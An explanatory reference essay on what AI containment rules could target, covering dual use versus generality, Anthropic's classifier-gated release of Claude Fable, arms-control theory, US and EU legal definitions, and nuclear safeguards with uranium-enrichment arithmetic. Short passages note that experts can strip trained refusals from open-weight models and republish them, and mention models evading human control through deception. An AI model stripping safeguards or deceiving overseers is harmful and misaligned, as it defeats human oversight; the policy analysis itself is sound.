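# Generality and dual use: what would the containment of AI target?

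## What containment means and why it needs a target

Containment, in debates about technology, means keeping a technology's spread and use within limits that people can set, check and enforce. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are hard to contain because a single model does so many things. Claude Fable 5.1, which the AI company Anthropic released in September 2026, can review a programmer's code and summarise a stack of biology papers. Without safeguards, the same model could help an attacker break into a system through a flaw in that code, or help someone use the biology to make a weapon. A legislator who wants to contain this model has to decide what the rule should restrict.

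Banning the model would prevent code review as well as break-ins. A ban on hacking would be narrower, but it could also block defenders, who have to find a flaw, just as attackers do, before they can repair it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic similarly said in June 2026 that the cyber and biology abilities of the model's predecessor could assist malicious actors and also support legitimate work.

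Anthropic dealt with dual use by releasing one model in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1, the form for general use, as having extra safeguards against certain tasks in "high-risk, dual-use domains such as biology and cybersecurity". Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards. Anthropic had done the same in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, giving Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* explains that classifiers (programs that sort incoming requests) in Fable 5 flagged prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects, and the system then either refused them or passed them to a weaker model.

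Anthropic was therefore restricting some requests from some people, not the model itself, and that line is hard to draw. SecurityBrief Asia reported that the handover to the weaker model happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Anthropic expected to catch some harmless requests. Developers complained, and by September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic had cut interventions on medical and biology questions by 85%, and some users could expect roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Legislatures and treaty conferences usually can't revise a rule in three months, as a company can, so their initial choice of what to restrict matters much more. A containment rule's control target is what it restricts, which may be a material, a machine, a training run, an ability, a body of information or a use.

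### Suleyman's argument

Containment is the central idea of *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI; Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. The book's glossary defines containment as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, in a review that Picciano reposted, traces the term to a 1946 telegram in which the diplomat George Kennan urged Washington to resist Soviet expansion. Shapiro also notes that the Cold War analogy is imperfect, because nobody is forcing AI on anyone and people adopt it because they want what it offers.

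In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), an excerpt from the book, Suleyman describes containment mostly as guardrails, meaning technical, social and legal mechanisms that work together and are strong enough to stop a runaway catastrophe. He reserves a sealed box for extreme cases such as rogue malware or pathogens. He also told Jamali (2023), in *It's imperative*, that people should always be able to slow or completely halt a technology at any point in its development or deployment.

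In the book's first chapter, "Containment Is Not Possible", Suleyman argues from history that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, then spreads, and its makers lose control over what people do with it. In a chapter reprinted as *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), he gives the example of Thomas Edison, who meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most buyers just wanted music. AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms) tend to spread in the same way, and states and companies are competing to advance them. A later chapter is called "Containment Must Be Possible", because Suleyman thinks that uncontained technology risks catastrophe, while the surveillance needed to suppress it completely would itself be dystopian.

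*The Coming Wave* counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread around the world, according to Air University's review of the book. These cases can't show that spread is inevitable, because a technology usually earns the name "general-purpose" by spreading, and one that stayed rare would not have been counted. Mitcham and Fuchs write in *AI's Wave* (2024) that professional historians would find the wave metaphor simplistic. Neither objection undermines the weaker claim that useful technologies are very hard to hold back once they get cheap, and that AI is useful and getting cheaper.

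### Four features that make AI hard to contain

Suleyman names four features of AI and synthetic biology that make them harder to contain than most earlier technologies. Each feature complicates the choice of a control target in a different way.

Asymmetry means that a small actor can do damage far out of proportion to its size. SuperSummary's study guide to the book recounts its example from the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, when a band of software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers fixed small explosives to drones and helped turn back a Russian column. Asymmetry makes gaps in a containment rule more dangerous. A limit that stops 95% of users may work very well for road safety but be useless against a technology that lets one person in the remaining 5% do enormous harm.

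Suleyman uses "hyper-evolution" to mean very fast improvement. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), he and the political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that the computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. More important for containment, they reported that three years after OpenAI released its model GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth of the size. A rule written in 2020 around models as big as GPT-3 would have missed these smaller models.

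An omni-use technology has a great many uses. Suleyman contrasts a nuclear weapon, which has one purpose, with a computer, which has as many as its owners can think of, and he argues that the more uses a technology has, the harder it is to contain. The term overlaps with two more common ones that are easy to confuse, dual use (one item can serve both a legitimate and a harmful end) and generality (one system can do many different kinds of task). Omni-use causes the legislator's difficulty with Fable, because targeting a technology is nearly the same as targeting the harm only when the technology does one thing, and a rule against a technology that does thousands of things is mostly a rule against harmless work.

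In an interview with Wiblin, *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023), Suleyman separates two dangers that people often treat as one: people with bad intentions using a model, and the model itself being dangerous. A rule about who may use a model addresses misuse. It does much less to prevent harm that nobody asked for from a model acting autonomously, meaning without a person's direction, because the user may have no bad intentions.

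### The nuclear exception, and what it leaves open

Nuclear weapons look like the main counterexample, and Suleyman concedes much of this. Dawn's *Tech's promise & peril* (2024) quotes him describing nuclear technology as the most "contained technology in history", which he attributes to non-proliferation policy and to the weapons' cost and complexity. In the interview with Jamali, he said that the number of nuclear powers had fallen from 11 to seven. The usual count today is nine, but that is still far fewer than the 25 or so that President Kennedy expected by the 1970s, as Joseph Nye recalls in The Jordan Times' *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?*.

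Nuclear weapons have still been partly contained. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that the knowledge of how to build a bomb spread quickly despite secrecy, and that countries of modest means such as Pakistan and North Korea showed that a determined government could use it. But states had a fair amount of success in limiting the spread of the weapons themselves and the fissile material they require (uranium or plutonium able to sustain a chain reaction). Suleyman himself doubts that this success carries over to AI, because bombs are expensive and require handling dangerous materials, while AI software is cheap and available to millions of people.

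Shapiro thinks Suleyman is too pessimistic about containment in general. He argues that law and culture already push back, and cites the Chinese scientist who revealed in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. The scientist went to prison for three years, and Shapiro knew of no similar reports in the five years that followed. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that societies never refuse a technology. But editing the genes of a future child is a discrete act that a court can describe in a sentence, and most genetics can carry on without it. Governments could likewise ban chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerator chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, because CFCs are a short list of compounds. In both cases, people who wanted a ban could specify what to ban. These two cases and the bomb don't prove that a clear target is necessary, and it plainly isn't sufficient, but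 they suggest checking whether AI has one before declaring it containable or uncontainable.

### How developers make, run and release a model

Most proposals for a target attach to some stage in a model's life, so a little technical background is needed.

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. OpenAI's first language model, GPT-1, had 117 million in 2018. In 2023, outsiders thought GPT-4 had over a trillion. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

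The weights start more or less random. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model slightly more accurate. Most of the model's broad knowledge, both harmless and harmful, comes from this stage. Further training shapes how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use this to make models better at jobs such as programming and to train them to refuse certain requests.

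Developers measure the scale of training by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per weight for each word-piece of text. Pretraining a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion word-pieces therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which requires thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

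Running a finished model takes much less computing than training it. The weights stay fixed while the model turns a user's request into an answer. Bremmer and Suleyman make this a central objection to control through hardware. They argue that a government may be able to keep a rival from getting the chips to train an advanced model, but once somebody has trained it, operating it takes far fewer chips.

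How widely a model spreads after training depends on who gets the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests to them. Fable is closed, which is why Anthropic could put classifiers in front of it in June and loosen them in September. If a developer publishes the weights, making the model open, anyone can download them, and the developer can't filter requests to those copies or recall them. A closed model can also become open by accident or theft, as happened in March 2023, when Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its debut.

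When a developer releases an open model's weights, they include the refusals trained into the model, but they also give people the means to remove those refusals. Wiblin first called the removal trivial, then withdrew the word when Suleyman answered that it takes significant expertise. The difference may not matter much for containment, because one expert who removes the refusals can publish the altered copy, and after that nobody else needs the expertise.

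### Four tests for a control target

A good control target should pass four tests. They are this reference's own yardstick, and no law or treaty lays them down.

1. Restricting the target prevents the harm. A ban on CFCs works on the very chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
2. Restricting it spares ordinary use. The Ottoman restrictions on printing in Arabic script failed here, since they held back harmless books along with seditious ones.
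3. Other people can check compliance. An inspector can examine an airliner and its maintenance records, and Suleyman, in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), credits strict licensing for how safe aircraft have become.
4. The restriction keeps working as the technology changes. Screening mail-order DNA for dangerous sequences does less good once a DNA synthesiser costs a few tens of thousands of dollars and fits on a garage bench.

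In the 2023 excerpt, Suleyman also gives a checklist for judging how hard a technology as a whole will be to contain. It includes whether the technology's price is falling, whether safe alternatives exist and whether it favours attack over defence. The four tests apply instead to a particular target proposed for containment, and one technology can have both good and bad targets.

No target will pass all four tests perfectly, because doing better on one can mean doing worse on another. A ban on computers would prevent a great deal of cybercrime, but it would also end almost all legitimate computing. "Prevents the harm" also needs a sensible reading, because much of the information an attacker can get from a model is already on the web. Suleyman told Wiblin that he asks what new risk a model adds to the risks people already live with. In 2023 he judged that Meta's open model Llama 2 had added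 no significant catastrophic risk, but he warned that this would not hold for future generations. A rule that is pointless for one generation of models can therefore become badly needed for a later one.

Containment could target the computing power used to build a model, the model's overall capability, specific dangerous capabilities such as finding and exploiting software flaws, or dangerous knowledge. Some rules restrict the purpose, the user or the developer rather than the technology itself.

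## Dual use and generality, and the difference between them

Claude Fable's skill at finding software flaws is dual use, since defenders and attackers both need it. Fable is also general, because the same model can translate a letter or summarise a biology paper. These two properties cause different problems for anyone drafting a containment rule, and a remedy for one can leave the other unsolved. Discussions of AI policy often conflate them.

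### Two senses of dual use

In arms control and export control, an item is dual use if it has both civilian and military applications. *Dual use in biology and biomedicine* (Lentzos, 2015) starts from this meaning, and governments use it to decide which exports need a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of states coordinate their export controls.

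Biologists usually use "dual use" in a different sense, which doesn't require military involvement. Ienca and Vayena (2018), in *Dual use in the 21st century*, quote the World Health Organization's definition of "dual use research of concern", which covers life-sciences research "intended for benefit, but which might easily be misapplied to do harm".

The civil–military and benefit–harm senses of "dual use" overlap, but some uses fit one distinction differently from the other. When an army vaccinates its soldiers, the use is military but harmless. When a criminal gang locks up a hospital's computers for ransom, the use is very harmful but not military. Treaty negotiators mostly want to know what a rival's armed forces could do with a technology, so they need the civil–military sense. A company deciding whether its model should answer a request needs the benefit–harm sense, as do most people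 who worry about the misuse of AI.

In either sense, the label "dual use" fits nearly everything. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual use to some degree. Even a harmless net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for disabling satellites. The title of an article in Issues in Science and Technology, *When All Research Is Dual Use*, expresses the same complaint. Calling AI dual use therefore tells legislators very little, because they need to know how hard it is to separate the good uses from the bad ones.

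### A drug-discovery model turned round

One of the clearest demonstrations of dual use in AI involves a system that does only one job. Fabio Urbina and colleagues worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company that uses AI to look for new medicines. When the organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited the company to talk about how people could misuse this kind of AI, "the thought had never previously struck us," the researchers wrote in 2022.

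King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how researchers changed their software, which normally penalised toxicity when it proposed new molecules, to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic. One was a nerve agent so lethal that a few salt-sized grains can kill a person, and some of the new molecules appeared to be even more toxic.

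Nobody made any of these molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction, and producing a weapon would take much more than a list of candidates. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) adds that existing arms control, such as the rules on chemical warfare agents, would limit or prevent some of this weapons development. The researchers were less comfortable about the step from predicting molecules to making them, because many companies synthesise chemicals to order, a business the researchers called poorly regulated.

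The experiment is still informative about dual use, because a drug developer needs software that recognises poisons in order to avoid them. A rule that removed this ability would remove a safety check from medicine. The researchers instead suggested that developers let outsiders query their models through an online interface and share code and data only on request. They also wanted a hotline for reporting people who work on toxic molecules for non-therapeutic purposes, and better ethical training for students. These proposals all leave the ability intact and address who uses it and how they behave.

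### General-purpose technologies and general models

In the standard account, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in the 1990s, a general-purpose technology spreads through many sectors, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The steam engine and the computer are the usual examples. The term describes a technology's role in an economy, not what any single machine can do. Electricity is a general-purpose technology even though some electrical machines, such as toasters, have only one use.

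In this report, generality is a property of a single system. A system is general if it can perform many different kinds of task, including tasks it was not built for. Machine learning was spreading through the economy well before large language models, but mostly as separate narrow models, such as one to filter spam and another to translate French. A single large language model can do both, along with many other tasks.

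This change matters for containment. When a general-purpose technology reaches people as narrow devices, a government can regulate it one device at a time. It can restrict the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium, for instance, without restricting the electric motors that spin them. With a general model, there is no separate device to restrict.

Dual use and generality can each occur without the other:

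- **Dual use but narrow.** A long-range rocket can put a satellite into orbit or a warhead on a city, and it does almost nothing else. The drug-discovery software is an AI example.
- **General but not very dangerous.** A small language model can draft a letter, summarise an article and answer trivia questions. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes a recital of the EU's AI Act under which a model with a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as showing "significant generality". A model this small could write spam, but it would be a poor assistant for a weapon-maker.
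- **Both.** Fable can do thousands of harmless tasks, and some of its abilities would be very useful to an attacker.

### Two obstacles for a containment rule

Suppose a developer could remove a general model's ability to find software flaws without damaging its other abilities. Generality would no longer be an obstacle, since people could still use the model to translate letters and summarise papers. Dual use would still be a problem, because the people who repair software rely on the same ability as attackers and would lose it too.

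Suppose somebody builds a program that only finds security flaws. A government could ban it without affecting people who use AI for translation, so generality isn't an obstacle. But the government would still have to decide whether stopping attackers from using the program is worth taking it away from defenders. Dual use is a problem even for a perfectly isolated ability, and a rule can only get around it with some information about the user or the purpose.

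This distinction helps explain why Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable's classifiers mostly deal with generality, because they sort requests by subject and leave ordinary sessions alone. But a request's subject doesn't show whether the user is a defender or an attacker, so Anthropic dealt with dual use by choosing who could have Mythos 5.

In practice the two obstacles make each other worse. A developer watching for misuse has to pick the few worrying requests out of an enormous number of ordinary ones, and then guess what each is for. Cleanly removing one ability, as in the first thought experiment, is also unrealistic, because finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on being able to read programs, which ordinary code review also requires.

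### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

Dual use does not make arms control impossible. Vaynman and Volpe point out that every modern arms control deal limits something with at least some civilian use. They therefore treat dual use as a matter of degree and ask which features of a technology make an agreement between rival states easier or harder.

They start from a trade-off between detection and disclosure. Each side needs enough information to catch the other cheating, but the same information can reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) illustrates the problem with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided real assurance,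 but also opportunities for espionage. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests.

According to Vaynman and Volpe, two properties of a technology determine how painful this trade-off is.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it on four attributes: whether the military version has different physical properties, whether developers make it by a different process, whether armed forces deploy it in recognisable ways, and how quickly somebody could convert the civilian version to military use. A battleship, with its heavy guns and armour, is easy to distinguish on all four, while many military drones look just like civilian ones. When distinguishability is low, a state can cheat in plain sight, so its rivals need to inspect it much more closely.

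Integration is how widely and deeply a technology is used across the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe adapted the idea from the economics of general-purpose technologies, and they judge it by how pervasive the technology is and how much each additional unit costs. High integration makes inspection riskier for the country being inspected. An inspector who examines one kind of drone may learn about the weak points of other drones, or about equipment stored nearby. Even a visit to a civilian drone factory could reveal trade secrets and how many military drones the country could build in a war. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns much less about a country's other forces, because nuclear technology is mostly kept apart from everything else.

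The two properties combine in four ways. Vaynman and Volpe compared these combinations with the historical record for 24 weapon technologies, from railcars and torpedoes to cyber weapons. Some technologies changed so much over time that they count more than once, which makes 29 cases.

| Distinguishability | Integration | What the theory predicts | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
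| Low | Low | Cheating is hard to spot, but states can tolerate close inspection | 6 | Nuclear technology |
| High | High | Inspection is risky, but states need less of it | 16 | Warships |
| Low | High | A "dead zone" in which agreements fail | 5 | Cyber weapons |

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without providing for inspections, since intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. In the dead zone, by contrast, states need intrusive inspections to detect cheating but can't accept them because the inspectors would see too much.

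The cases that changed over time are the most persuasive. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and space missions, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket had become distinct. Missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets were larger and took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit long-range missiles in the SALT treaties.

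Early satellites had a few recognisable jobs. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with it to sabotage it, and armies and businesses had both come to depend on satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all three failed. At one point the Soviets wanted to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Cold War politics can't easily explain these failures, because the same two governments signed a missile treaty in 1979 and another, with elaborate inspections, in 1987.

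The evidence for the dead zone is weaker than the name implies. It rests on five cases (cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and modern space technology), and states did reach an agreement on biotechnology, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as evidence for their theory because it has serious verification problems. That is reasonable, but it means that a signed treaty and a failed negotiation can both support the theory.

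Vaynman and Volpe end by applying the theory to AI, and they are very pessimistic. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI from the outside, with any signs of its purpose hidden in the code, so inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings. They also expect AI to be part of so many other products and weapons that states will refuse that access. They conclude that efforts at international control will face "insurmountable challenges".

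They suggest that states try to manage what a country does with AI rather than what it possesses. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage is done. In a 2024 talk, announced in CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), the pair also placed the foundation models behind today's chatbots in the dead zone. They proposed studying how AI changes existing weapon platforms, which governments have a better chance of controlling.

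### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

That placement seems right for AI as a whole, because soldiers and office workers can use the same model and an inspector can't tell its purpose from its weights. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear verification, where experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. Researchers are studying how neural networks work internally, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

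There are still several reasons to be careful with the conclusion.

Vaynman and Volpe's 24 technologies are all weapons or weapon platforms. They deliberately left out components, means of production and "enablers" such as electricity, which improve other equipment without being weapons themselves. Their appendix quickly codes some of the excluded technologies, and rates semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Vaynman and Volpe warn against treating this as more support for the dead zone. States never seriously tried to limit these technologies because they had little to gain from doing so, and including them would probably overstate the effect of technology. AI is much more like electricity than like a torpedo, and Vaynman and Volpe call it an enabling technology. Their forecast for AI therefore extends a theory about weapons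 to a kind of technology they had excluded. The forecast may well be correct, but the 29 cases don't test it directly.

The National Institute for Public Policy argues against AI arms control altogether. It says that treating AI as a class of weapons that negotiators can count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over the inputs to it. This is a good objection to a treaty on "AI", but it has less force against a treaty on one of the inputs, such as chips, which can be counted.

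That leads to a second problem: "AI" may be too broad a category to place anywhere. Under Vaynman and Volpe's codebook, researchers divide a technology into subtypes and periods when these differ, as with rockets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) divides AI in a similar way. It accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but argues that the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a different case. A superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. No economy or army can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet, so integration would be low. States could reduce the remaining risk by keeping the training computers away from the ones that run military AI.

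The paper also argues that verification wouldn't have to be perfect. If a race is dangerous enough for everyone, each state would prefer to hold back as long as it is reasonably confident that the others are holding back too. Inspectors would only have to keep that confidence above a threshold that falls as the danger of a race rises.

The weak point in this argument is distinguishability. Giant data centres are easy to see, but companies also use them to train commercial models. An outside observer couldn't tell whether a training run was meant to produce superintelligence or a better coding assistant, and the developer might not know which it had produced until it tested the result. Permitted and prohibited training would be distinguishable only if the treaty restricted all training above some size, whatever its purpose. The control target would then be computing power, and superintelligence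 would be the reason for choosing it. The paper also concedes that control would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or train superintelligence with far less computing power.

Daley applies Vaynman and Volpe's theory to these large computing clusters and finds that they don't fit neatly into any of its categories. Clusters are promising to monitor because they are physical installations that draw a lot of power and depend on a concentrated supply chain. But one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computers and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

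A third reply to the pessimists is that technology might make inspection less revealing. *Dual Use Deception* assumes that close inspection reveals a lot, but cryptographers have ways to prove a statement about a computation without showing the computation. In principle, a country could prove that its chips had not been used for a forbidden training run while revealing little else.

These methods are not ready to support a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that one well-known family of proofs still required enormous amounts of computation in early 2025 and failed to hide a model's design. It describes confidential computing, in which hardware shields data even while processing it, as more promising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls methods for checking how chips are used, with minimal access, underexplored. Daley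 cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but considers it conjecture whether anything similar would work against a hostile state. He also warns that better analysis tools help a monitor both detect cheating and extract secrets from harmless-looking data, so the monitored country may respond by sharing less.

Finally, the theory is about agreements between rival states, but much of AI containment doesn't involve such agreements. Inspection is much less risky when a government inspects a company on its own territory, because the company isn't handing military secrets to an enemy. Distinguishability remains a problem, since the government still can't tell a good use from a bad one by looking at the model. Inspection also still carries some risks. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies that join the voluntary US review of new models may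 face more probing questions about the models' design and training data, and that government systems that hold these details could attract attackers.

The dead zone is a good reason to doubt that rival states could agree to limit AI in general, or even military AI. Whether they could agree to limit large training runs is an open question, and most of the argument doesn't apply to domestic law.

### Two legal definitions

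In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which defined a "dual-use foundation model". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the definition is still one of the most careful attempts to describe a dangerous general model.

Under the text in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a model had to meet all of these conditions:

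- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally using self-supervision (learning from raw data that people have not labelled).
- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is "applicable across a wide range of contexts".
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws; and evading human control through deception. Safeguards didn't exempt a model, which was sensible because people can remove them from an open model.

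Despite its name, the definition is mostly about generality and danger. Broad training and broad application make a model general, and the last condition adds a dangerous ability. The definition does not require that this ability also have a good use. Finding flaws has one, but it is hard to think of a legitimate purpose for deceiving people in order to escape their control.

The EU's AI Act has a broader category, the "general-purpose AI model". The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the full definition in *General-purpose AI models*. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other systems. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

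The AI Act deals with danger separately from this definition, in *Article 51*, which sets out when a general-purpose model also counts as having "systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Both laws also attached training compute figures to their rules.

A harmless language model with a billion parameters would probably count as general-purpose in Europe, but it is far too small for the American definition. A frontier model such as Fable would meet both. The drug-discovery software is clearly dual-use, but it meets neither definition because it isn't general, so it would have fallen outside the legal category of "dual-use foundation model".

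A newer American order moves away from generality. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, told agencies to define a "covered frontier model" by its cyber capabilities, using a classified testing process, and to assess how advanced models could serve both attack and defence. This is closer to dual use in the ordinary sense, since it concerns one ability with two opposite uses. But a test of that ability can only measure how well a model finds flaws, a skill equally useful to people who repair software and people who attack it.

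## Why nuclear control has fissile material and AI has no equivalent

Nuclear inspectors also face dual use, since enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. They largely manage this by tracking fissile material, which every nuclear bomb needs. People who want to contain AI often look for a comparable ingredient, and they usually suggest the specialised chips used to train and run large models.

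### An ingredient that every bomb needs

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of an atom, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and these split further nuclei. Very few materials can keep this going. The two that matter most for weapons are plutonium and uranium-235, a slightly lighter form of uranium. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain a chain reaction on its own. Plutonium barely occurs in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing.

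Early planners took some comfort from atomic energy's dependence on uranium. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, published the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* points out that the need for uranium gives the problem boundaries, and that protecting the world from misuse would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

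Fissile material is also hard to make. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical, so an ordinary chemical plant can't separate them. Enrichment plants instead use the roughly 1% difference in their mass. They turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so it passes the gas on to the next. Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that fuelling one large power reactor takes about 2,900 modern centrifuges running all year. Four companies had nearly all of the world's enrichment capacity in 2022, according to figures in the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

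Finally, fissile material is a physical substance, so inspectors can weigh it and nobody can copy it. Every further bomb therefore needs its own supply, and if a thief takes ten kilograms of plutonium, the owner may notice that it is missing.

### Keeping accounts in kilograms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. It plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it is measured by uranium-235 content. The amount is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, and 75 kg in uranium below 20%, which needs more processing before it can be used in a bomb.

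The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components, assuming everything else was ready. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would take 7 to 10 days, and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months. Inspectors therefore visit a store of plutonium more often than a store of reactor fuel.

The accounting works like a shop's stocktaking. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of material, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should end the year with 520 kg. If inspectors find only 512 kg, the missing 8 kg is "material unaccounted for", and somebody has to explain it. The cause may be innocent, since powders and liquids stick to pipes and every measurement has some error. But a state could also hide a theft within that measurement error. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes replacing real fuel with dummy fuel and borrowing material from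 another site during inspections.

Nuclear control depends on negotiated thresholds called significant quantities, which are partly administrative choices. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that they are not the minimum needed for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. If the IAEA adopted the American figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. Member states therefore have a financial reason to keep the 8 kg figure, even if a state could make a weapon with less.

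### How much of the work is done at reactor grade

Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapon designers prefer more than 90%. The safety margin is narrower than it looks, because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches reactor grade.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). In Holdren's example, the plant starts with natural uranium, which is 0.7% uranium-235, and leaves waste that is 0.3% uranium-235.

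1. The goal is 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium at 93%. Because the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, the amount of 5% reactor fuel it needs is (0.93 − 0.003) ÷ (0.05 − 0.003), or about 19.7 kg.
2. Making each kilogram of that fuel took 7.29 SWU, so the fuel already represents 19.7 × 7.29, or about 143.6 SWU.
3. Enriching the fuel from 5% to 93% takes another 58 SWU.
4. The total is 201.6 SWU, of which 143.6, or 71%, went into making ordinary reactor fuel.

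Enrichment mostly consists of removing uranium-238. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach 5% uranium-235, and then only about 130 more to reach 93%.

| Uranium-235 content | Typical use | Share of the work towards 93% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | None |
| 5% | Most power reactors | 71% |
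| 20% | Some advanced reactors use fuel just below this level | About 90% |
| 60% | Highest level Iran is known to have produced | 97% |
| 93% | Nuclear weapons | 100% |

The figure for 20% comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the others are based on Holdren's calculations. By his estimate, producing the 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a fairly efficient bomb would take about 490 kg of reactor fuel, roughly 2.5% of what one large reactor uses in a year. About 29 modern centrifuges could finish enriching that fuel in a year.

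Before the United States bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Holdren estimates that turning all of it into weapons-grade material, enough for 11 to 14 bombs, would have taken 1,500 separative work units (SWU). Iran's plants could do at least 60,000 SWU a year, so in theory this would have taken about nine days. Iran could also have made heavier, cruder bombs from the 60% uranium without enriching it further. Uranium is easy to weigh, but only if inspectors can get to it. In May 2026, after a second round of attacks, Holdren wrote that it was impossible to say how close Iran was to a bomb, partly because the public didn't know whether Iran could still reach the stockpile.

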